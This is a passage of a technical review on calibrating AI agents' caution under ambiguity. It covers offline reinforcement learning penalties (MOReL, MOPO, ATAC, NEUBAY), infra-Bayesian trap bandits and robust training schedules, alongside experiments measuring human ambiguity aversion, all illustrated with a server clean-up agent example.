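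Another weakness of a constant $\kappa$ is that it ignores how much data lie behind the nominal model. *A Bayesian Application of the Variational Preferences to Optimal Portfolio Choice* (André, 2024) develops a variational rule for investors that uses the observed sample of returns. The server agent could similarly penalize each damage rate by one unit of utility for every nat by which its log-likelihood on the operators' record falls below that of the best-fitting rate. It would then refuse to run the script after one failure in 50 runs but go ahead after two failures in 100, although its nominal model would be the same in both cases.

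## Simulations of agents with narrow and wide sets

An agent should become less cautious as its record grows, as it does when the penalty on each damage rate is calculated from the operators' runs. Offline reinforcement learning applies this idea to whole sequences of decisions. The agent learns from a fixed log of past actions and their results and cannot experiment while it learns, so it should trust its model less the further it moves from what the log covers. Researchers test such agents in simulators, where they can measure how much reward an agent loses for a given amount of caution.

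### Distance from the training data

An agent that plans with a learned model picks the actions the model rates highest, including some that rate highly only because the model is wrong about them. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained agents this way on four simulated robots. The agents often matched the leading methods of the time, but on some robots their performance fell sharply after a few hundred rounds of training, which suggests that they had learned to exploit the model's errors.

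Kidambi and colleagues' own method, also called MOReL, classifies every state-action pair as known or unknown. A pair is known if the agent can guarantee that its learned transition probabilities are within a total variation distance $\alpha$ of the true ones. In the agent's model, an unknown pair leads to a halt state, where the agent receives a large penalty at every step forever. The agent then looks for the best policy in this altered model.

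If the penalty equals the worst possible reward, no outcome is worse than the halt state. The agent then behaves like a maxmin agent whose ambiguity set has a total variation radius of 0 around the learned model for known actions and a radius of 1, the maximum, for unknown ones. In the server example, the operators' 50 runs might make the clean-up script a known action, so the agent would use the nominal damage probability of 0.02 and run it. The agent would treat a script missing from the log as certain disaster, however harmless it looked. On a type of server that the log doesn't cover, even leaving the server alone would lead to the halt state, so all actions would tie.

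Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in the altered model exceeds its true value by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha,$$

plus a term for errors about the starting state, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward or penalty. This can be a weak guarantee. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, a policy's total value lies between −100 and 100. An $\alpha$ of 0.01 then allows an error of 198, and limiting the error to 10 takes an $\alpha$ of about 0.0005. The cost of the pessimism depends on how soon the best policy needs an unknown action. If it never needs one, the halt state costs nothing.

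Calculating $\alpha$ requires the true probabilities, which nobody knows in practice. MOReL instead trains four neural networks on the same log and treats an action as unknown if any two disagree by more than a threshold that the designer tunes. It had the best average score on 12 of 20 combinations of robot and log, compared with 5 for the best earlier method. The agent's estimate of its own performance never substantially exceeded its true performance. MOReL's score depended heavily on the policy that produced the log. On a four-legged robot, it scored 3,663 with a log from a partly trained policy and 1,001 with a log of the same size from a random policy.

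These results are not a clean test of the halt state. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the code released with MOReL has no halt state and uses a penalty significantly different from the one in the MOReL paper. A later variant, in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), drops the large penalty and ends the episode with no further reward. This is still the worst outcome if all rewards are positive. If every step has a negative reward, however, the agent would have a reason to seek out unknown actions, because they would end the episode early.

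Another method from the same year grades the caution instead of drawing a boundary. *MOPO* (2020) subtracts from each predicted reward $\hat r$ a coefficient times the estimated error of the model:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a).$$

*Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that $u$ would ideally be an upper bound on the distance between the learned and true transition probabilities. If that distance is total variation, maxmin over an ambiguity set of radius $u$ lowers an action's value by at most $u$ times the gap between its best and worst outcomes. A penalty coefficient equal to this gap therefore penalises the action at least as much as maxmin would. In the server example the gap is 110, so the penalised value of running the script is $7.8 - 110u$, which is exactly its maxmin value. A coefficient of 55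 would halve the effective radius, and the agent would run the script until $u$ reached about 0.142 instead of 0.071.

The practical version instead trains several networks that each predict a spread of possible next states, and sets $u$ to the largest spread. *MOPO* acknowledges that this estimator has no theoretical guarantee, and that the coefficient should be larger where the estimator understates the error and smaller where it overstates it. The estimator also mixes ambiguity with risk. An agent that knew the damage probability to be exactly 0.02 would face no ambiguity, but it would still be penalized for the spread of outcomes it predicts.

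### How much caution helps

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) varied only the coefficient $\lambda$ in their agent. They measured how much 100 learned models disagreed about an action, divided this by the average disagreement over the log, and subtracted $\lambda$ times the result from the reward. The scores are averages over the tasks in each benchmark, on a scale where 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert.

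| Benchmark | $\lambda = 0$ | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 tasks) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9 tasks) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit, a robot hand (3 tasks) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze, navigation (4 tasks) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

On average across the twelve D4RL locomotion tasks, a mild penalty barely changes the score and a heavy one lowers it by more than a quarter. The effect varies widely between tasks. With a suitable penalty coefficient, the score for a one-legged hopping robot rose from 54.2 to 105.8 with logged data of medium quality, and from 24.5 to 48.2 with logged data from random behaviour. Each task that benefited needed a different coefficient.

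In AntMaze, where a robot must find its way to a goal, even the smallest penalty reduced the score to almost zero. A likely reason is that the agent receives a reward only at the goal but a penalty at every step. If the goal gave a reward of 1 and took 200 steps to reach, a penalty of 0.04 per step would add up to 8, ignoring discounting, so many small doubts would together make staying put look better than setting out.

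The sweep puts cautious agents at a slight disadvantage, because Ni and colleagues tuned the agent's other settings for $\lambda = 0$ and did not retune them for each penalty. Scores for the same method also vary a lot between papers. On twelve D4RL tasks with the same names, MOPO averages 36.6 in Kidambi and colleagues' comparison and 70.3 in Ni and colleagues'. That gap must come from something other than the penalty formula, such as the tuning, the code or the version of the data.

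Ni and colleagues also connect these penalties to the variational preferences of the previous section. With a KL penalty, the value of an action is approximately its expected value minus its variance divided by $2\kappa$. For the server agent with $\kappa = 100$, this approximation gives 6.6, close to the exact 6.1. Subtracting a measure of spread from the reward therefore approximates Hansen and Sargent's multiplier rule when the spread is small compared with $\kappa$.

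### Measuring the worst case against a reference

A badly chosen coefficient can make an offline agent worse than the people or program that produced its log. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by changing what the agent takes the worst case of. Their method, ATAC, looks at how much a policy improves on a reference policy, which they call relative pessimism. In the notation used earlier, with $\pi_0$ for the reference, the agent seeks

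$$\max_\pi \min_{p \in P} \big[ R(\pi, p) - R(\pi_0, p) \big].$$

The reference policy improves on itself by 0 under every model. If the agent can choose it, the best worst-case improvement is at least 0, so the agent never does worse than the reference under any model in the set.

In ATAC, the reference is the policy that produced the log, and the adversary is a critic that picks a value function instead of a transition model. For each candidate policy, the critic minimises the apparent improvement over the reference plus $\beta$ times the function's inconsistency with the logged rewards and transitions. The policy's true value function has no such inconsistency, so the minimum can't exceed the true improvement. The reference policy's apparent improvement is 0 whichever function the critic picks. The agent chooses the policy with the highest apparent improvement, so the chosen policy's apparent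 improvement is at least 0 and its true improvement is at least as high.

This argument holds for any $\beta$ of 0 or more. At $\beta = 0$, the rewards don't affect the critic, and the agent roughly imitates the log. Raising $\beta$ makes the critic fit the evidence more closely, which gives the agent more room to improve. A designer could therefore start at 0 and raise $\beta$ gradually in live use without performance dropping below the reference. In the starkest of Cheng and colleagues' comparisons, ATAC beat the reference for values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10, while a method that took the worst case of the total return did so only in a narrow range.

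The guarantee requires that the critic's class of functions include the true value function of every policy the agent considers, and that the agent be able to represent the reference policy and find the best policy in the game. The basic proof also assumes unlimited data from the log's distribution, and the agent must work in the same environment that produced the log. If the operators' log came from older servers, matching their policy on those servers would not guarantee any level of performance on new ones.

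ARMOR, a 2023 method by Bhardwaj and coauthors, applies the same principle to learned models. According to Ni and colleagues, it trains its model adversarially to minimise the difference in value between the current policy and a reference policy.

The server example shows how relative pessimism differs from ordinary maxmin. Suppose again that a server left alone may also fail. The ordinary maxmin agent runs the script because its worst case is −12, compared with −15 for leaving the server alone. But if the server would have been fine and the damage probability is 0.2, running the script is 12 worse than leaving the server alone. An agent whose reference is to leave the server alone therefore does not run the script.

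This protection also ties the agent to the reference policy, which it leaves only for a policy that does better under every model in the set. The status-quo theorem from the section on proofs therefore applies to whatever reference the designer picks. If the operators had always run the script and that were the reference, an agent with the set [0, 0.2] would keep running it, since stopping would give up 10 if the script is harmless. If the reference were not to run the script, the agent would never start. Relative pessimism therefore suits an agent that takes over from a policy known to be acceptable, but an agent that takes over from a poor policy has little reason to stop doing harm that only some of the models predict.

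### Learning without a penalty

Ni and colleagues wanted to know how well an offline agent could do without a penalty. They begin with an agent that repeatedly chooses between two arms of a slot machine. The log covers only one arm, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, the agent always picks that arm. Without a penalty, it tries the unfamiliar arm briefly and then commits to whichever seems better. It earns slightly less than the penalized agent when the unfamiliar arm is worse and considerably more when that arm is better.

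Their full method, NEUBAY, treats 100 learned models as a sample from a Bayesian posterior. It draws one model for each imagined episode and uses it throughout. The agent remembers what has happened so far, so it can learn to identify which model it is facing and adjust. It maximises its average return over the models, which makes it neutral towards ambiguity.

Removing the penalty exposes errors in the agent's value estimates that the penalty had hidden. After $H$ imagined steps, the agent has to estimate the value of everything that comes later, and it tends to overestimate this for unfamiliar actions. An error of $\epsilon$ in that estimate contributes $\gamma^H\epsilon$ to the value at the start. With $\gamma = 0.99$, about 95 per cent of the error remains after 5 steps but less than 8 per cent after 256. NEUBAY therefore imagines long episodes, often of 64 to 512 steps, while methods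 like MOPO typically use 1 to 5.

Model errors build up over long episodes, so NEUBAY ends an imagined episode when its models disagree more than they do anywhere in the log. MOReL has a similar cutoff but assumes the worst beyond it, while NEUBAY uses its ordinary estimate of future value. When Ni and colleagues made episodes stop sooner by lowering the threshold from the maximum disagreement in the log to the 90th percentile, the average D4RL locomotion score fell from 80.1 to 22.5, because shorter episodes made the agent rely more on its inflated value estimates.

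NEUBAY came close to the best cautious methods on D4RL locomotion and fell well short elsewhere.

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best cautious method in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 28.8 | 64.9 |

For Adroit and AntMaze, the comparison is with the best cautious method that learns a model, and the averages include tasks on which NEUBAY scored zero. NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of the 33 logs, though only 3 of those gains were statistically significant.

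NEUBAY's performance depended heavily on the type of log. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality logs and 5 of 7 medium-quality logs with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality logs that covered a narrow range of behaviour. This makes sense if caution mainly keeps an agent near the behaviour in its log. Staying close to a poor log is a bad policy, while a decent but narrow log gives the agent a good example to follow and little information about anything else. But lack of caution can't explain every failure on narrow logs, since penalties lowered the AntMaze scores further.

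An average score is also a poor measure of reliability. On the hopping robot, with a log of random behaviour as training data, NEUBAY averaged 24.5 with a standard deviation of 28.5 across training runs, while several cautious methods averaged between 30 and 34 with standard deviations below 2. An operator who can train and deploy only one agent might well prefer a cautious method. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest restoring the penalty where safety matters.

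### A trap behind the better-paying arm

Benchmarks with walking robots contain few disasters, so they may understate the benefit of caution. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent on a problem built to include a rare and very large loss. The agent uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor introduced in 2020. It can average over some uncertainties with ordinary probabilities and apply maxmin to others.

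Infra-Bayesianism also has its own rule for updating a set of models. When an observation rules out some histories, for each model, the agent keeps the value expected from them as a constant. This stops the agent from abandoning a plan it had good reason to make. In Grünwald and Halpern's example, updating every model on the signal in the usual way led the agent to toss a coin. With the constants included, the agent still counts what its plan would have earned after the other signal, and it keeps predicting the more likely value.

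The test problem has two arms. One pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The world can be safe or risky. In a risky world, each pull of the better-paying arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities for which arm pays better and maxmin for whether the world is risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that put a probability on the world being risky, sometimes a very wrong one. A greedy agent always picks the arm with the highest expected payoff. The table shows each agent's total expected regret over a run.

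| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Runs with a loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

The numbers are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a trap that has a 1 per cent chance of going off each time. In a risky world, the trapped arm is then worth $0.7 - 10 = -9.3$ per pull on average and the other arm 0.3, so each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to the regret. The infra-Bayesian agent typically pulls it once, before it can tell the arms apart. The badly informed Bayesian typically pulls it more than 60 times, because only a loss of 1,000 proves to this agent that the world is risky.

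In a safe world, the worse arm yields 0.4 less reward per pull on average, so the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 39.6 is exactly 99 pulls of that arm. The agent uses what it learns from its pulls to avoid the better arm, because that is where the trap would be. No number of successful pulls of the worse arm could show that the better one is safe, so the regret grows by 0.4 per pull for as long as the run lasts. Cohen and Hutter's agent could sometimes let its mentor try the better arm, but this problem has no mentor.

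A greedy Bayesian with the right probability does exactly as well as maxmin in the risky worlds, so the contrast between 9.6 and 609.6 does not show that maxmin is better than Bayesian reasoning. On the same assumptions, pulling the better-paying arm gains 0.4 in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so a Bayesian should avoid it when the chance of a risky world is above $0.4/(0.4 + 9.6)$, or 4 per cent. Even a rough estimate would be enough, since a Bayesian who started at 50 per cent, or even 5, would avoid the arm too. The Bayesian in the experiment failed because it put the chance at 1 per cent when it was actually 99 per cent.

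Like someone with insurance, the maxmin agent gives up about 39 in a typical safe world to save about 600 in a typical risky one. If a designer has good reason to put the chance of a risky world below 4 per cent, maxmin loses more than it saves on average. A designer who can't say whether the chance is above or below 4 per cent has a reasonable case for maxmin, but the case depends on the size of the possible loss. If the trap's penalty were 100 instead of 1,000, the threshold would rise to 40 per cent.

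Aryal and colleagues also tested an agent that could not learn about the arms. One arm gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process may change both probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It would do so even if the first arm had given more reward for a long time, because an adversary could be making that arm look attractive. This is sensible if an adversary is plausible, but it gives up reward needlessly if the probabilities are only a little unstable. The comparison again favours the infra-Bayesian agent, because the Bayesian agent that does worse puts all its belief on one extreme pair of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent that considered all permitted pairs equally likely would also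 pick the second arm.

### Widening the set during training

The size of the set can affect whether the agent learns to act competently, as well as which action looks best to it. Early in training the agent does everything badly, and under a harsh worst case almost all its attempts look equally bad, so it has little to learn from. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, therefore start with a small KL radius and raise it as the agent improves.

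The speed of the increase depends on what extra radius would cost. The previous section matched each KL radius to a value of $\kappa$, and $\kappa$ is also the rate at which the worst-case value falls as the radius grows. At a radius of 0.193 nats, for example, $\kappa$ is 50 for the server agent, so another 0.01 nats lowers the worst-case value of running the script by about 0.5. In a task with many steps, these costs add up. If $\bar\kappa$ is the average over the states the agent visits, $\eta_t$ the current radius and $\eta^*$ the target, the update is

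$$\eta_{t+1} = \eta_t - s\left( \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bar\kappa + 2c\,(\eta_t - \eta^*) \right),$$

where $s$ is the step size and $c$ sets how strongly the rule pulls the radius towards the target. The radius grows while this pull outweighs the cost. It stops growing at

$$\eta^* - \frac{\gamma\,\bar\kappa}{2c\,(1-\gamma)},$$

which is below the target unless extra radius costs nothing. A designer who wants a guarantee at the target radius may therefore end up with an agent trained for a smaller one. Satheesh and colleagues prove a bound on this gap, which shrinks as $c$ increases.

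They used a target of 1 nat per step, which gives a very wide set. At that radius, the highest damage probability in the server example was about 0.43. After training, they changed physical properties of the simulated robots at random, by up to 10 per cent in the mildest tests and up to 50 per cent in the harshest. The table gives the average returns for the hopping robot with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and DDPG.

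| Radius during training | PPO, changes up to 10% | PPO, up to 50% | DDPG, up to 10% | DDPG, up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1,083 | 416 | 675 | 353 |
| Fixed and wide | 529 | 267 | 815 | 415 |
| Rising at a constant rate | 894 | 413 | 1,067 | 520 |
| Random | 540 | 313 | 1,217 | 629 |
| Rising with the agent's progress | 1,280 | 474 | 993 | 555 |

With PPO, a fixed wide set gives a worse agent than no robustness, even under the large changes that robustness is supposed to protect against. Letting the radius rise with the agent's progress gives the best result. With DDPG, the fixed wide set is better than none, and picking the radius at random beats every schedule in the table. The results vary a lot between training runs. For DDPG with changes of up to 10 per cent, the adaptive schedule's 95 per cent interval is 993 plus or minus 544. Satheesh and colleagues report an average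 gain of 24.1 per cent across their experiments, which supports starting with a small set but not any particular schedule.

These tests draw the changes at random, so they measure average performance over a range of conditions. A maxmin agent trains for the worst model in its set, and nobody checked how it performed under that model. An agent could therefore score lower than another on these tests and still perform better in the worst case.

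*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) leaves training unchanged and adds caution afterwards. An agent trained in the usual way plans a few steps ahead before each action, while an adversary shifts every predicted state, within a chosen radius, towards one the agent values less. On the hopping robot with an altered body mass, a wider radius improved performance up to a point. Results were stable for settings from 0.045 to 0.075 and worse at 0.12. The operator can change the radius without retraining the agent, so finding that range takes much less work.

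The agent also needs to know where its model is reliable. Herremans and colleagues use MOReL's measure of disagreement between models to stop planning early. When they removed this check in a test with a robot arm, the robust agent did worse than the original one, because both the adversary's shifts and the agent's own changes of plan led it into states the model had not learned.

### What toy problems and benchmarks leave out

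The robots in these benchmarks can't decline a task or ask for help. A robot that stands still scores badly, so excessive caution appears as a low score and never as the refusal that worries a designer of the server agent. The scores also don't reward an agent for stopping when it should. To measure whether a set is too wide in the sense used here, a benchmark would need a fallback with its own value and some tasks in which the fallback is the right choice.

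Rare disasters are also almost invisible in these scores. Ni and colleagues trained six NEUBAY agents per log and evaluated each on 20 episodes, for a total of 120 episodes per log. A policy that caused a disaster once in 100 episodes would have a 30 per cent chance of causing none in 120, and one that caused a disaster once in 1,000 would have an 89 per cent chance. If a disaster did happen, such as a robot falling over, the agent would lose only the rest of that episode's reward. A designer can't conclude from such scores that it is safe to drop the penalty on an agent that might destroy a payroll database.

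The trap bandit includes a serious loss, but Aryal and colleagues included the trap in every agent's hypotheses. They motivate infra-Bayesianism on the grounds that the real world is too complicated to be on any agent's list of hypotheses, yet in this experiment the true world is always on the list. The badly informed Bayesian gave the true world too little weight, which is a different failure from leaving it out. A maxmin agent whose set contained only safe worlds would have pulled the trapped arm just as the Bayesian did. They also limit their program to problems with a few possible outcomes and no changing state, so the experiment can't show whether the agent could handle a long task in which early actions determine what is possible later.

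Ni and colleagues also chose two settings for each log by trying them in the true environment. Researchers usually do this on offline benchmarks, including for the cautious methods in the comparison. Someone deploying an agent on unfamiliar servers would have to choose the penalty, the threshold or the radius before seeing how well it worked. Ni and colleagues suggest testing candidate settings on the learned models instead, but the penalty is supposed to guard against errors in those same models.

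## Experiments on people's caution under ambiguity

A designer who has to set an agent's caution before seeing how well it works could copy the caution that people show. Economists have measured people's caution in laboratories and surveys, usually with bets on small prizes. The results show that most people's choices don't fit some decision rules, including maxmin over every possible model. They provide much less evidence about how wide people's ambiguity sets are.

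### Changing the odds until people are indifferent

In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve replaced the balls in Ellsberg's three-colour urn with cards. Some were red, and the rest were black or white in an unknown mix. Subjects chose between betting on red and betting on black in some questions, and between betting on "black or white" and betting on "red or white" in others. The proportion of red cards changed after each answer, so three answers to one kind of question placed a subject's switching point in one of eight ranges.

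Under the principle of insufficient reason, black and white are equally likely because nothing favours either. In both kinds of question, someone who follows this principle switches to the bet that includes red when a third of the cards are red. A maxmin subject who considers every mix possible bets on red rather than black no matter how few red cards there are, but prefers "black or white" to "red or white" until half the cards are red.

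About a third of the observations lay next to the prediction of insufficient reason, compared with the 6 per cent expected from random answers. Maxmin was the only theory in the comparison that did no better than random answers. People leaned only slightly away from ambiguity. In the best-fitting statistical model, the average subject's underlying switching point is 31 per cent red. Subjects follow their underlying preference 90 per cent of the time when it favours the bet with known odds, and 80 per cent when it favours the ambiguous one.

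Many earlier experiments found far more ambiguity aversion, perhaps because they often asked only one kind of question. In the last version of Binmore and colleagues' experiment, 73 per cent of observations looked ambiguity-averse in the choice between red and black, but only 48 per cent did in the two-colour choice. The experimenters also counted out and shuffled the cards in front of the subjects. Someone who suspects the experimenter of rigging the deck has good reason to prepare for the worst, so some of the caution in other experiments may be distrust of the experimenter.

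The method of payment can also hide aversion. Subjects in this experiment were paid for two of their choices, picked at random, and earned an average of 22 dollars at Harvard and about 13 pounds in London. Someone who bets on black in one question and on white in a matching one can treat the random pick as a coin toss between the two colours, which removes the ambiguity. *Randomize at your own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2021) found evidence that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects hedged in this way, combining their choices instead of treating each one separately. Binmore and colleagues removed the easiest hedge from the last version of their experiment and still found little aversion, though a more complicated hedge remained possible.

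### Dividing money between accounts

Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment*, asked 154 students and staff at Berkeley to divide a budget among three accounts in 50 rounds at varying prices. Only one account would pay out. The first had a known 1/3 chance of being that account, and the other two had unknown chances adding up to 2/3. Each subject received the payoff from one randomly chosen round, at 50 cents a token. A subject who put equal amounts in the two ambiguous accounts avoided ambiguity altogether.

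This design can distinguish kinked rules, such as maxmin and alpha-maxmin, from smooth ones. An ambiguity-averse subject with a kinked rule puts exactly equal amounts in the two ambiguous accounts over a range of prices, much as Dow and Werlang's investor stays out of the market. A subject with a smooth rule does so only at exceptional prices. Leaving aside portfolios that were completely safe or that left an account almost empty, subjects held nearly equal amounts in the two ambiguous accounts 32 per cent of the time, which favours the kinked rules. But they also held nearly equal amounts in an ambiguous account and the unambiguous one 26 to 28 per cent of the time, and neither kind of rule explains this. Ahn and colleagues suggest a more general pessimism, in which people give extra weight to low payoffs even when they know the odds.

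When they added this pessimism to the kinked model, they could not reject ordinary expected utility for 64 per cent of subjects. About 13 per cent were averse to ambiguity or sought it, and 25 per cent, including a few subjects also counted in another group, showed general pessimism or optimism, which neither original model allows for. The 64 per cent probably overstates the share of neutral people, because a test on 50 noisy choices can easily miss a mild aversion.

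Without the extra pessimism, the median estimate of $\alpha$, the weight on the worst case, was 0.51, and no subject's estimate reached 1, the value for plain maxmin. Ahn and colleagues calculated these estimates by assuming that every subject's set contained all the probabilities from 0 to 2/3 for each ambiguous account. With that set and $\alpha = 0.6$, a subject makes the same choices as a plain maxmin subject whose set runs from 0.27 to 0.40. All 38 subjects with significant ambiguity aversion could therefore have been using maxmin with narrower sets. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that $\alpha$ alone does not measure aversion unless the set is known.

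### The same choice from different sets

Von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2022), in the online appendix to *The Distribution of Ambiguity Attitudes*, derive a formula that makes the problem easy to see. Suppose a person's best estimate of an event's probability is $p$, and the set contains every probability from $(1-\delta)p$ to $(1-\delta)p + \delta$, so that its width is $\delta$. An alpha-maxmin person then considers a bet on the event exactly as good as a lottery with a known winning chance of

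$$m = (1-\delta)\,p + (1-\alpha)\,\delta.$$

Economists call $m$ the matching probability. For an event with $p = 0.5$, it falls short of 0.5 by $(\alpha - \tfrac12)\,\delta$. The choice depends only on this product, so a larger width can offset a smaller $\alpha$. The table shows three people who would bet identically on such an event. Its last column applies their settings to the clean-up script, whose nominal damage probability is 0.02.

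| Width $\delta$ | $\alpha$ | Matching probability, $p = 0.5$ | Matching probability, $p = 0.2$ | Value of running the script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.16 | −14 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.22 | −24 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −56 |

A designer who saw only the first kind of bet couldn't tell which of these settings to copy. A bet on a less likely event distinguishes the three people, because the matching probability responds less to $p$ when the set is wider.

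### Bets on the stock market

An experimenter can use symmetry to work out what people believe about an urn, but not what they believe about the stock market. In *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018) introduced two indexes that can be measured without knowing people's beliefs, one for ambiguity aversion and one for insensitivity to likelihood. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2021) developed the idea further in *Belief hedges*, using sets of events chosen so that the unknown beliefs cancel out.

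Von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2025), in *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes*, applied the method to 2,177 Dutch people in six survey waves from 2018 to 2021. Participants chose between a lottery with known odds and a bet on the Amsterdam stock index, either of which could win them 20 euros. The bets covered three outcomes for a 1,000-euro investment in the index after six months: a value above 1,100 euros, below 950, or in between. Participants also considered bets against each outcome.

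Whatever someone believes, the probabilities of the three events add up to 1, and those of their opposites add up to 2. If a person treated the bets like ordinary lotteries, their matching probabilities would have the same sums. The Dutch averages add up to 1.28 and 1.50. The total is 2.78 instead of 3, which indicates mild aversion, and the aversion index is $(3 - 2.78)/6$, or about 0.04. The gap between the two sums is 0.22 instead of 1, so the insensitivity index is $1 - 0.22 = 0.78$. If the formula for $m$ is right, insensitivity equals the width $\delta$ and aversion equals $(\alpha - \tfrac12)\,\delta$, which gives a very wide set and an $\alpha$ of only about 0.55.

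These averages also count against plain maxmin, whatever the set of models, unless mistakes account for them. People valued a bet on a large rise at 0.36 and a bet on a large fall at 0.36, but valued a bet that paid in either case at only 0.42. A population of maxmin agents with the same values for the separate bets would value the combined bet at 0.72 or more on average, because no model in an agent's set can give either event a probability below that event's minimum in the set.

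In 14 per cent of the relevant comparisons, participants mistakenly gave a narrow event a higher matching probability than a broader event that contained it. Von Gaudecker and colleagues therefore estimated a model with random errors, which lowered the median insensitivity from 0.82 to 0.60. They then sorted the participants into four types. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from each type's averages.

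| Type | Share | Aversion | Insensitivity | Implied $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near neutral | 30% | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Ambiguity-averse | 27% | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Ambiguity-seeking | 23% | −0.05 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| High noise | 20% | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

After correction for measurement error, a person's results in the early waves predicted the later ones almost one for one. Aversion also carried over fully from the stock market to bets on winter temperatures, while insensitivity carried over only in part, with a coefficient of about 0.6. This pattern fits the view that aversion is a personal trait and the width of the set depends on what the bet is about. A designer could then copy people's attitude toward ambiguity and size the set from evidence about the servers.

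However, insensitivity may not measure the width of a set. Baillon, Huang and colleagues found that time pressure made people more insensitive but not more averse to ambiguity. They suggest that people in a hurry perceive more ambiguity, but such people may just be worse at telling likelihoods apart. The Dutch results also fit this second explanation, because the near-neutral type had by far the best numerical skills. Henkel (2024) designed a preregistered experiment to test the link between perceived ambiguity and insensitivity, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Relationship between Perceived Ambiguity and Likelihood Insensitivity*.

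The calculation of $\alpha$ also assumes that the set has the same width for every event. Without a restriction like this, choices usually reveal only whether $\alpha$ is above or below one half, as Frick and colleagues showed. An experimenter can instead announce the range of possible probabilities, but subjects may not take the whole range seriously. Asking people directly what they consider plausible, or collecting Frick and colleagues' second ranking, avoids the equal-width assumption but requires more than a record of choices.

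### Caution outside the laboratory

These small bets do help predict how people invest. In the Dutch sample, the ambiguity-averse type was 23 percentage points less likely than the near-neutral type to own risky assets. The gap shrank to 8 points after von Gaudecker and colleagues controlled for wealth, risk aversion, numerical skills and other characteristics. *Ambiguity aversion and household portfolio choice puzzles* reports a similar pattern in a representative survey of American households, using bets on Ellsberg urns. More ambiguity-averse people were less likely to hold stocks, as the theory of the no-trade range suggests, but more likely to own stock in the company they worked for. Relying on one firm for both salary and savings is risky, so this looks like Ellsberg's point that familiar dangers feel like known risks. These are only correlations, though, and something else about these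 people could explain both their bets and their investments.

### Copying people's caution

The estimates give strange results when applied to the server agent. With the average Dutch aversion and insensitivity, the agent would treat the 2 per cent chance of damage as 33 per cent and value running the script at −27. Even the near-neutral type's settings give a value of −7. The Dutch bets concerned events that had historically happened between 24 and 76 per cent of the time, so a 2 per cent chance is far outside the range the researchers tested.

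Using only $\alpha$ from the portfolio experiment doesn't work either. With the experiment's median of 0.51 and the set [0, 0.2], the script is worth about −1 and the agent refuses. In the experiment, an $\alpha$ of one half meant neutrality because the set was centred on equal chances for the two accounts. The midpoint of [0, 0.2] is 0.1, five times the nominal damage probability, so a similar $\alpha$ is not neutral here.

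Most of these experiments also offered only gains. Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, used bets on stock indices to test both gains and losses. They found that people avoided ambiguity for likely gains and unlikely losses, but preferred it for unlikely gains and likely losses. A designer who measured people's caution with unlikely gains could therefore conclude that they like ambiguity, when the same people would avoid it in the server agent's situation, where the loss is unlikely.

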